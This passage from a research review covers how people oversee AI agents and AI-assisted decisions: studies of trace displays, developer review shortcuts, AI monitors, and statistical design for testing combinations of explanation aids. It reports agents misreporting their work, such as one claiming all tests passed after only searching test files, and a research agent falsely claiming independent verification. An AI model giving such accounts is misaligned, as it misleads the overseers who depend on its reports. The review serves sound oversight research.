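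Participants' comments suggest another reason for the flowchart's poor result. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page.

The third study compared the original trace with a redesigned display, using 12 new participants. Each person judged four answers, two correct and two incorrect, with each display. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The redesign placed the requirements and assumptions beside the trace and linked them to highlighted text and screenshots. It also added a short summary of the agent's path and links to the websites the agent had used.

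| | Original trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Seconds per answer | 233 | 221 |
| Seconds per wrong answer caught | 271 | 230 |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

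The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages. The redesign did not improve error detection in this sample, although with so few cases the true difference could be nearly 30 points in either direction. The small rise in overall accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two more correct answers. When participants caught an error, they did so about 41 seconds faster with the redesign, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

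The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but with the redesign they were about equally confident in both. A manager who sent low-confidence decisions for a second check would probably find fewer of the remaining errors. The rise in confidence for accepted wrong answers was large (0.85 standard deviations), but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

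Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements raised confidence. The ticks relied on the agent's own account, so the display ticked a requirement even when the trace wrongly reported that the agent had met it. But the study tested the ticks, assumptions, highlights and links only together, so any of them could have raised confidence or saved time.

### Finding a step and judging the result

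Two other studies had more encouraging results, but their questions were easier. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people looked up facts in agent traces, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. With a new visual interface, they took 90 seconds per question and were 93% accurate, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One very low score with the dashboard contributed to the accuracy gap. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information, so the gain probably came from how the new one arranged them.

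*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared an interactive diagram of a coding agent's actions with ordinary text logs. The 20 participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error occurred and what had caused it. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% with the logs, taking 100 seconds.

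People given these questions knew what to look for, but participants in the third Magentic-UI study first had to work out which of the agent's assumptions might be wrong. A display can make a trace much faster to search without making that judgement easier.

Some tasks have no single right answer, so although a log can show which choice the agent made, the reviewer still has to decide whether it was acceptable. In the first Magentic-UI study, aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average, the highest or only the weekend prices. One of the three also noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, and decided that this was good enough.

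### What developers check in practice

Professional developers are selective about what they read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The evidence is the developers' own accounts of what they did.

The developers said they checked plans, code changes, test results and the agent's summary of its work. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They had usually divided the work into small tasks, which made it easier to wait for the result. How closely they checked the result depended on the consequences. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

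Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming outputs, explanations and summaries for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects

For example, one developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The code "looked legit", but a beginner would find that hard to judge.

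Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent does. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar point about the volume of material. It also warns of approval fatigue, in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop attending to what they approve. More alerts could therefore make each one less effective.

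The first shortcut is risky because agents often depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions, 2,646 of which had both a recoverable plan and a log of actions. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. Developers were just as likely to change the agent's code later when it had followed its plan closely, so departing from the plan was not a sign of bad work. But a reviewer who has read only the plan may not know what the agent did.

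### When the agent writes its own evidence

An agent's plan, reasoning, stated confidence and summary can all come from the same model, so one misunderstanding can affect all four. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the work is right, as with a classifier's confidence score and highlights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 80 right. Its summaries report success on all 80 and on 15 of the 20 failures. A reviewer who reads a summary that reports success can be 84% sure that the work is right (80 out of 95). If the misunderstandings behind those 15 failures also produce equally reassuring reasoning and high confidence, reading these as well leaves the figure at 84%. If the reviewer instead runs a test that the agent did not write, and it passes all 80 correct results but only 3 of the 15 failures, a pass raises the figure to 96% (80 out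 of 83).

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with the log and found that the average report mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims about them. Short reports are useful, but the share of actions a report left out was a weak sign of trouble. It was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

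They also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They converted each record into a sequence of action types, such as "read", "write" and "run", and calculated:

(steps the report shares with the plan − steps it shares with the log) / steps in the report

Steps count as shared only if they appear in the same order. Say an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file and edits it twice. Its report describes reading, editing and testing. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the score is (3 − 2) / 3, or +0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan.

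The median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Agreement between plan and report may therefore be least informative when the agent has not followed its plan. Part of the correlation could come from the method, because both measures depend on the same log. If the software wrongly classed an edit as "run", the log would appear to differ from both the plan and the report.

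Some agents reported checks they had not done. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only that it had searched the test files. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the right essay title but wrongly claimed to have independently verified every part of the answer. A reviewer who checked only the title would have learned to trust the report's claims about verification.

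Using another AI system to check the claims may not solve this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check claims against the log when simple rules couldn't settle them. A person reviewed a sample of 99 such claims and judged 63 unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of those 63, so it was far too lenient, though the sample doesn't measure how often agents' claims are false in general.

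The log is better evidence because the agent does not write it. It is not fully independent, though, since the agent chooses which tests to run and may have written them. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had a similar problem when they used passing tests instead of reading the code. One stressed that a person must take full responsibility for the tests.

Another developer gave two different agents the same prompt and trusted their reports more if the reports agreed. That is better than one agent agreeing with itself, but both agents could misread the same ambiguous prompt. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a more specific check for data taken from clinical trial papers. A separate verifier rereads the page cited for each value, and the system marks the value for review if the verifier does not find the same one. Unlike the ticks in the Magentic-UI redesign, this mark can contradict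 the first agent's account. The verifier found the same value 98.9% of the time.

### Tying a report to recorded evidence

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, apply the same idea to whole traces. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, organises a trace in three steps:

1. It splits the trace into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph from the agent or a command with its result. Each piece keeps an identifier and its place in the trace.
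2. It groups the pieces by activity, so that what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported appear together.
3. It groups activities into tasks and links related tasks.

Fixed rules organise the trace, so the display does not add another AI-written account. A second AI system, called the monitor, reads the organised trace and flags a decision for the user to confirm, citing one or two pieces of evidence. For example, if a user wants to keep saved data and the agent's clean-up code might delete it, the monitor can cite the code and prompt the user to decide.

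Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models as monitors on 100 real coding sessions, showing them only the part of each session before the user objected to something. On average, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 56% of sessions with the organised trace and 51% with the raw one. The gain was larger on a set of altered code repositories whose existing tests still passed, where the average score for locating the changed code rose from 0.41 to 0.56 out of 1.

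Sun and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the method removed. These results allow a rough estimate of how grouping the evidence by activity (step 2) interacts with organising it by task (step 3). The table shows the share of sessions in which the monitor cited correct evidence.

| Monitor | Raw trace | Grouped by activity | Organised by task | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
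| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% | 52% | 53% | 57% | +5 |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 51% | 49% | 61% | +16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 54% | 45% | 57% | +9 |

In all three contrasts, the two features together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, and for two of the models neither feature helped by itself. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a combination, but the readers were AI models, not people. The raw trace also differed from the other versions in small ways, and each contrast is uncertain by roughly ±20 points if the results are treated as independent.

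Finding more problems is only useful if the monitor doesn't also raise too many false alarms. In a separate test, 50 of the 100 sessions contained a decision worth raising.

| Monitor | Problems flagged, raw trace | Problems flagged, organised trace | False alarms, raw trace | False alarms, organised trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
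| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

The organised trace improved both measures for every model. But real problems may be much rarer than in this test. If 5 sessions in 100 contained a problem, GLM-5.3 would raise about 3 correct alerts and 15 false ones with the organised trace, compared with about 2 correct and 34 false with the raw trace. This is a large improvement, but most of the alerts a reviewer checked would still be false.

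Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan did not define "best". One setting was 70% accurate and found every positive case, while the other was 80% accurate but found only a third of them. Without the method, Codex chose the more accurate setting and did not ask the user. With it, Codex asked which measure mattered more, and the user chose accuracy.

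The final choice was the same, but the user had made it knowingly. In all five tasks, Codex disclosed the main problem only when it used the method. Five pairs of runs are too few to show how reliable this is, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether people catch more of an agent's errors when they see the organised evidence.

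## How to detect an interaction between explanation types

Most of the earlier experiments were not designed to test an interaction, and few were large enough to detect one of realistic size. A team that wants a firmer answer for its own review screen can work in this order:

1. Name the decision that depends on the result, such as whether to add highlights to a screen that already has a confidence score.
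2. Choose a set of screens that allows the right comparison.
3. Set the smallest contrast that would change the decision, and calculate how many reviewers and cases it takes to detect it.
4. Collect cases with enough AI errors, and register the analysis plan before anyone takes part.
5. Estimate the contrast with a model that allows for differences between reviewers and between cases.
6. Repeat the comparison at the AI's normal error rate before changing the live system.

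### Which screens to compare

Testing two aids for an interaction takes four screens, because each aid can be on or off. Each further aid doubles the number of possible screens, so five aids make 2⁵ = 32. A full factorial design tests all of them, while other designs use fewer screens but answer narrower questions.

| Design for five aids | Screens | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 32 | Every separate effect and every interaction |
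| Suitable half fraction | 16 | The average effect of each aid and all ten pairwise interactions, if interactions among three or more aids are negligible |
| Cumulative | 6 | What each aid adds to the ones before it, in one fixed order |
| Remove-one | 6 | What each aid contributes when the other four are present |

The remove-one design suits a team that wants to know which aids it can drop from a crowded screen. It estimates each aid's effect with only one combination of the other aids present, as does the cumulative design that Papantonis and Belle used for income prediction, so neither design can detect an interaction.

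*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) describes a trial that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with two cut-down versions, the smaller of which contained only behavioural activation. Every patient received behavioural activation, so the trial could not show what the other components would do without it. The three groups did not differ significantly, which some observers misread as evidence that behavioural activation was enough by itself. The groups also had only 50 patients each. By one estimate that the paper cites, a trial needs 274 per group to detect the smallest difference that matters clinically.

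Adding a plain screen and five single-aid screens to the remove-one design brings the total to 12 screens. The team can then check whether an aid helps less alongside the other four than it does alone. If it does, the team still won't know which of the other four is responsible.

A half fraction can identify the pair. One suitable half is every screen with an even number of aids: the plain screen, the ten pairs and the five sets of four. No screen has a single aid, so the team has to compare averages. For confidence scores and highlights, it adds the average accuracy of the four screens with both to the average for the four with neither. It then subtracts the average for the four with the score but not the highlights, and the average for the four with the highlights but not the score. The effects of the other three aids cancel out, except that any three-way interaction among them is mixed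 into the result, which statisticians call aliasing.

Some half fractions cannot separate all pairwise interactions. The textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* describes a 16-run experiment on the manufacture of springs, built on the interaction of four of its five factors. That choice makes the interaction between heating temperature and heating time indistinguishable from the one between transfer time and hold-down time. A design's resolution describes which effects it can separate. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure* recommends resolution 5, where resources allow, because it keeps all pairwise interactions separate from one another.

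Figures in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, show how badly aliasing can mislead. In a full experiment with three factors and eight runs, switching the second factor from low to high changes the result by 1.5 units on average. In a half fraction, which uses four of the same runs, the estimate of this effect is 16 units. The difference comes from an interaction of −14.5 units between the other two factors, which the half fraction cannot separate from the second factor's effect.

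Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations involves similar compromises. Watkins and Newbold's own trial tested seven components of online therapy on 767 adults with depression, using 32 of the 128 possible combinations. Its resolution 4 design separates the average effect of each component from the interactions between pairs of components, but it can't separate some of those interactions from each other.

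With the same total number of judgements, a half fraction estimates ten pairwise contrasts about as precisely as a four-screen experiment estimates one, because each contrast uses the data from all 16 screens. However, these contrasts are averages over the other aids and may not match the contrast when the other aids are absent.

Statisticians have argued about that difference since the 1930s. According to the historical review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), Jerzy Neyman objected in 1935 that experimenters want to know a treatment's effect in a specific setting, and that factorial experiments have little power to detect it. Frank Yates replied that nobody had claimed the two kinds of effect were identical.

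A half fraction is least safe for testing overload. A fourth aid might do harm only when the other three are present, which is a higher-order interaction of the kind the design assumes is negligible. A team that suspects overload would do better to choose three aids and test all eight combinations.

### A model with a product term

Let A be 1 when the screen has a confidence score and 0 when it does not, and define B in the same way for highlights. A regression for the accuracy of each judgement is then:

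accuracy = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃(A × B) + reviewer + case + error

The coefficient b₃ on the product is the interaction contrast. If accuracy is 60% with neither aid, 66% with the score, 64% with highlights and 65% with both, then b₀ is 60, b₁ is 6, b₂ is 4 and b₃ is −5.

The reviewer and case terms are random effects, so the model treats the people and cases in the experiment as samples from larger populations. These terms account for differences in reviewers' skill and cases' difficulty. Without them, the model would treat 20 answers from one person like answers from 20 people, and its margin of error would usually be wrong. The model should also let the effects of the aids vary between reviewers if each reviewer uses several screens, and between cases if each case appears on several screens.

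AI correctness enters as another variable, C, which is 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong. The accuracies from Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, with A for retrieved passages and B for the written explanation, fit this equation:

accuracy = 49 + 5A − 14B + 3(A × B) + C × [12 + 13A + 40B − 21(A × B)]

The contrast is +3 when the AI is wrong (C = 0) and 3 − 21 = −18 when the AI is right. A model without C would combine the two into one number that depends on how many wrong verdicts the researchers included.

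Expertise can be added in the same way, as a variable E that is 1 for specialists. The coefficient on A × B × E is the difference between specialists' and non-specialists' contrasts when the AI is wrong, and the coefficient on A × B × C × E is the change in that difference when the AI is right. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, so something other than expertise may cause such a difference.

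### Percentage points or log-odds

Each answer is either right or wrong, so researchers often use logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a correct answer instead of the accuracy. This can change the conclusion about whether the explanations interact. In the next example, the last column shows what reviewers with both aids would score if the effects were additive on that row's scale. Effects on the odds are multiplied, since adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds.

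| Scale | Neither | First aid | Second aid | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Odds | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 5.67 | 6 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.79 |

The contrast is −5 percentage points, which looks clearly sub-additive, but it is almost zero (−0.06) in log-odds. Each aid doubles the odds of a correct answer, and doubling the odds twice from 60% gives about 86%, very close to the actual 85%.

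The interaction contrast can have opposite signs on the two scales. If accuracy is 80% with neither aid, 90% with each alone and 97% with both, the contrast is −3 percentage points but +0.47 in log-odds.

Percentage points measure how many more correct decisions a team will get from a screen, so they suit most design choices. Log-odds are more useful for comparing groups or tasks that start from different levels, because a gain from 90% to 95% halves the errors while a gain from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. They also reduce the distortion from a ceiling. But log-odds are not a neutral standard either. *Asymmetric Independence Model for Detecting Interactions between Variables* (2015) simulated an interaction of fixed size in a logistic regression, and its size under another definition of independence changed as the separate effects grew.

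The same issue arises with response times. If a review takes 20 seconds with neither aid, 30 with one, 40 with the other and 60 with both, the contrast is +10 seconds. But there is no interaction in ratios, because one aid multiplies the time by 1.5, the other by 2, and both together by 3.

Some interactions appear on any sensible scale of accuracy, such as when highlights help on a plain screen but do harm beside a confidence score. This kind of reversal is stronger evidence that two aids interfere with each other than a combined benefit smaller than the sum of their separate benefits. In other cases, the team can fit the model in log-odds, convert its predictions to percentages for the expected mix of cases, and report the contrast on both scales.

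### Significant, non-significant and additive

Suppose highlights raise accuracy by 6 points on a plain screen and by 3 points beside a confidence score, each with a standard error of 2.5. The 6-point gain is significant (6 / 2.5 = 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.96) and the 3-point gain is not (1.2). These results don't show that the score weakens the highlights, because the difference between the gains is 3 points with a standard error of about 3.5, which is compatible with no difference. Testing b₃ directly avoids the mistake of inferring an interaction because one gain is significant and the other is not. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many small studies seem to find interactions.

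A non-significant b₃ does not prove that the effects are additive either, because the study may have been too small to detect an interaction. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), 70 people judged whether news items were true. When the AI was wrong, participants agreed with it in the end about 61% of the time, whether they saw only its prediction and score or also saw highlighted words. Each rate comes from 140 judgements. If those judgements are independent, the true difference between the rates could be as large as 11 points in either direction.

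To support a claim of additivity, a team can use an equivalence test. The team first chooses a margin, the largest contrast that is too small to matter in practice, say 3 points. It then tests whether the contrast is above −3 and whether it is below +3. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the effects are additive for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the contrast lies entirely between −3 and +3.

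The film experiment would fail that test. Its contrast was +1.8 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the 90% interval runs from −1.8 to +5.4. The data therefore show neither an interaction nor additivity to within 3 points. A team should set the margin before seeing any results, because otherwise it could choose one just wide enough to pass.

### How many judgements a test needs

The variance of the contrast is the sum of the variances of the four accuracies, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows. One small group can therefore make the estimate imprecise even if the other three are large. With *n* independent judgements per screen and accuracies near 70%, the variance is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / *n*, or 0.84 / *n*.

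An 80% chance of detecting a contrast at the 5% level requires it to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). For a contrast of 5 points:

*n* = 2.8² × 0.84 / 0.05² ≈ 2,630 judgements per screen

That is more than 10,500 judgements in total. The film experiment had 2,000 judgements per screen, which gives 80% power only if the contrast was about 6 points or more.

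Judgements from the same person are not independent, because good reviewers tend to be right again and again. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in judgements comes from such stable differences between people. If it is 0.05 and each person judges 20 cases on one screen, the required number of judgements rises by this factor:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The team now needs about 5,140 judgements per screen, or 257 people. With four screens, that makes roughly 1,030 people.

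If each person instead judges five cases on each screen, differences in overall skill cancel out, and about 500 people are enough. This assumes that the aids affect everyone equally and that experience with one screen does not change how people use the next.

Adding more people cannot make up for having too few cases. Suppose the contrast varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 cases, the choice of cases alone gives the average contrast a standard error of 15 / √20, or 3.4 points. Detecting a 5-point contrast requires a standard error of 1.8 or less, so the team needs at least 71 cases, no matter how many people judge them.

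Sample-size formulas for experiments with random effects for both people and cases are fairly new. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) derives one for an interaction and tests it on a hypothetical psychology study with 25 items. With a target of 90% power, simulated studies of the recommended size achieved between 87.8% and 90.2%. For yes-or-no answers, a team can simulate the experiment a thousand times with plausible numbers and count how often the analysis detects the contrast.

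### Why half the effect takes sixteen times the sample

An experiment large enough to show whether an aid works is usually far too small to show whether its effect depends on another aid, because of how each estimate divides the data. Suppose *N* independent judgements are spread equally over the four screens, with the same variance σ² on each.

The average effect of highlights compares the half of the judgements made with them to the half made without:

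variance = σ² / (*N*/2) + σ² / (*N*/2) = 4σ² / *N*

The interaction contrast combines four averages, each based on only a quarter of the judgements:

variance = 4 × σ² / (*N*/4) = 16σ² / *N*

The variance of the interaction estimate is four times that of the average effect estimate, so its standard error is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is only a quarter as large. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so raising the ratio to that of the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many judgements. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains the figure this way.

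The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half as large. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction by shape, including ones where an effect reverses, disappears or only weakens. The table applies three of these shapes to highlights that raise accuracy by 6 points on a plain screen.

| Effect of highlights beside a confidence score | Contrast | Judgements per screen |
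|---|---|---|
| Reverses, to −6 points | −12 | About 460 |
| Disappears | −6 | About 1,830 |
| Halves, to +3 points | −3 | About 7,320 |

With reviewing tools, the change is more often the kind in the last row, where an aid still helps but helps less. In a comparable example from Data Colada, if a two-group study needs 100 people to detect an effect, a four-group study needs 800 to show that something else reduces the effect by 70%.

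Testing whether the contrast depends on AI correctness is even harder, because it means testing a three-way interaction. The historical review of factorial trials quotes the statistician David Byar's calculation that a three-way interaction has 16 times the variance of an average effect. If the interaction is half the size of the average effect, detecting it takes 64 times the sample.

A small pilot study is a poor guide to the effect size to plan for. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, imagine a medical pilot with 200 patients in which a treatment raises survival by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true gain is 1 point, a study planned around the pilot's estimate would have only one-sixteenth of the patients it needs. Detecting an interaction half the size of that 1-point gain would take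 another 16 times as many patients, or about 250 times the number originally planned.

Gelman and colleagues suggest taking the effect an intervention should have when it works as intended and dividing it by four. One halving allows for the intervention working less well in ordinary conditions, and the other for people it doesn't affect, such as reviewers who never look at a new panel on their screen. A team that hopes for an 8-point gain from highlights would plan for 2 points, and for an interaction smaller than that.

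Interactions can seem as easy to estimate as other effects if software codes absent and present aids as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, because all the coefficients then have equal standard errors. But the coefficient on the product is only a quarter of the interaction contrast, so a coefficient of −1.25 means an interaction of −5 points.

### Planted errors and realistic error rates

A good AI system may not be wrong often enough for a team to measure over-reliance. If reviewers judge about half of the wrong verdicts correctly, detecting a 5-point contrast takes around 3,140 judgements of wrong verdicts per screen. Reviewers would have to make almost 21,000 judgements per screen to produce that many if the AI's error rate is 15%, or about 7,800 if it is 40%.

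Researchers therefore add errors on purpose. Yao chose 25 news items so that the AI was wrong about 10 of them, and warns that the overall accuracy and reliance rates do not estimate performance under the AI's natural mix of errors. A team can partly correct for this by weighting the results for right and wrong verdicts by how often each occurs in practice. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the contrast was −18 points when the AI was right and +3 when it was wrong. The overall contrast would be −7.5 points if half the verdicts were wrong and −15.9 if a tenth were.

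Weighting cannot correct for the error rate's effect on reviewers' behaviour, though. Reviewers who see an error in every second case will probably become suspicious, while those who see one in every 20 may stop looking. The large experiment with many errors therefore needs a follow-up at the normal error rate, even if that follow-up is too small to measure the contrast precisely.

Planted errors should be mistakes the AI has really made, shown with the explanations it gave at the time. An invented error also needs an invented explanation, and reviewers may find its flaws easier or harder to notice than those in a real one. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. In a live system, the software must stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

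The AI may also be wrong more often on harder cases, which would make it difficult to separate the effect of AI correctness from the effect of case difficulty. If the task allows it, the team can address this by showing the same case with a correct verdict to some reviewers and a wrong one to others.

### Learning and carry-over

People who use several screens can carry what they learn from one to the next. Someone who has compared similar bird images may recognise the species later without them. If this raises accuracy on the plain screen by 2 points and changes nothing else, the contrast also rises by 2 points, because the formula adds accuracy on the plain screen. A real contrast of −2 would then be measured as 0, as if the effects were additive.

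Rotating the order of the screens, as in the film experiment, does not remove this kind of carry-over. Yao rotated groups of news items across five screens and mixed the screens at random within each session. No screen always had the easiest items, but a person could still see a highlighted item just before a plain one. Giving each person only one screen avoids the problem but roughly doubles the number of people needed. A compromise is to show the screens in blocks, rotate which comes first, and check whether each person's first block alone gives a similar contrast across people.

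People who are asked for an unaided answer first may correct themselves simply because they get a second look. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected decisions in stages. Yao included a condition in which participants reconsidered their answers without any AI output, which shows how much they change their minds anyway.

### Registering the analysis in advance

Five aids make ten pairs to test. If no interactions exist and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Choosing among outcomes, scales and subgroups makes a false discovery even more likely. Data Colada considers searching through many possible tests the most likely reason that so many interaction studies appear to succeed.

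Before collecting data, researchers should publish a plan that specifies the main pair of explanation types, the outcome, the scale, the equivalence margin, the rules for excluding participants, the sample size and the exact statistical model. Other analyses are still worth doing, but researchers should label them as exploratory.

### Information that reviewers leave unused

A contrast can show that two aids have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, but not whether the aids overlap or reviewers fail to use the information in them. One way to find out is to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. This decision-maker knows how often each combination of signals accompanies each outcome and always makes the choice with the highest expected score. A signal's value is the ideal decision-maker's expected score with it minus the expected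 score without it.

Suppose ideal accuracy is 60% with neither aid, 72% with the score and 70% with highlights. If it is 73% with both, the aids mostly overlap, whereas at 82% their separate gains of 12 and 10 points add up fully. In the 82% case, reviewers who reach only 65% with both aids are failing to use the information, and a better layout or more training might help.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use this approach to measure what a signal could add to the decisions people already make. If R is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, D is the reviewers' decisions and V is the signal, the measure is:

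unused value = R(D and V) − R(D)

A value near zero means either that the signal says little about the right answer or that reviewers' decisions already reflect it.

Guo and colleagues applied this to a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, compared with about 15% for the decisions people made alone and about 30% for those they made with the AI's help. People who had the AI's help therefore left much of the information in its predictions unused. Taking account of flickering faces could also have improved people's decisions more than the AI's predictions, which suggests that a highlight could mark the flickering.

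They then ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Two AI models had almost the same average error (14.3% and 14.5%), but one also used two features that participants could not understand, so it could add more information to their estimates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly says that the value of AI assistance depends on the AI's and the person's information together, not on the AI's information alone.

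With the model that had more to add to human guesses, average error fell by 6.0 percentage points when people saw no explanation, 5.9 when they saw feature weights, and 6.9 when they saw feature weights plus highlights on the features where the AI added most. With the other model, error fell by only 5.3 points when people saw both weights and highlights.

These results are promising but have two weaknesses. The highlights never appeared without the feature weights, so the experiment cannot show whether the two interact. The published regression also has no interaction term for explanation and round (before or after seeing the AI), so it assumes that the spread of people's errors shrinks by the same proportion in every group. A group could seem to improve more partly because its errors were larger overall.

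*Explanations are a Means to an End* proves a limit on what most explanations can do. A heat map calculated from an X-ray and a verdict adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. It can help a real reader only by drawing their attention to something they would have missed. This limit does not apply to passages retrieved from outside sources.

The same paper reanalyses a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points and similar reviews raised it by 8, but words highlighted at random raised it by 7. Some of the benefit of highlighting may therefore have come from having any highlights at all. A team testing a new panel could check for this by including a version with uninformative content.

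Evaluators also need to measure how often reviewers follow the AI separately from how well they judge when to follow it. A reviewer may follow the AI too often overall, or follow it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a way to calculate the loss from each problem. Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is might reduce over-reliance, but reviewers who trust it on the wrong cases need information that helps them recognize those cases.

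All these calculations need enough data to estimate how signals relate to correct answers. With images or long texts, a flexible model can memorise the examples and make the ideal score look perfect, so the estimate has to come from cases outside the model's training data. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) averages a signal's contribution over all combinations with other signals, but this covers only recorded signals, and a radiologist may know something about the patient that is in no dataset.

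A pilot in which reviewers work without the new aids can give a team a rough estimate of which pairs of explanation types have enough unused information to justify an experiment with thousands of judgements. In the reanalysis of Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so a test without explanations could have predicted that they would hardly help.

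## How to compose an oversight dashboard

A designer has to decide what reviewers see and when. The evidence favours showing reviewers the case and material they can check, then asking for a first judgement, and only then showing the AI's verdict and reasons. It also favours not showing reviewers some cases at all. However, most of this evidence comes from lay people, and one large study recommends showing the AI's prediction from the start.

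### Should reviewers see the AI's prediction?

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, showing evidence without the verdict led to no significant over-reliance, which supports leaving the verdict out. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also studied fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), but concluded that people respond too little to AI predictions. Their best policy automates the cases where the AI is confident and shows people the AI's full prediction on the rest.

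The method depends on a curve, V(x), which is how often people classify a statement correctly after seeing *x*, the AI's probability that the statement is true. The probabilities are calibrated, so about 81% of statements rated 81% are true. Following the AI therefore gives an accuracy of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, and a designer should automate the cases where this accuracy exceeds V(x). The table gives three points on the estimated curve.

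| Probability shown | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The shape of the curve determines how precise the displayed prediction should be. Suppose the AI rates half of a batch at 24% and half at 81%. People who see the separate ratings should get about 76% right, the average of 73% on the first half and 79% on the second. If they saw only the average rating of 52.5%, they would get about 63% right. Showing precise predictions improves accuracy in this way whenever the curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards towards both ends.

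Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 online participants, who each judged 30 statements. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The curve was approximately convex, and the AI outperformed people when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies with about 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
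|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
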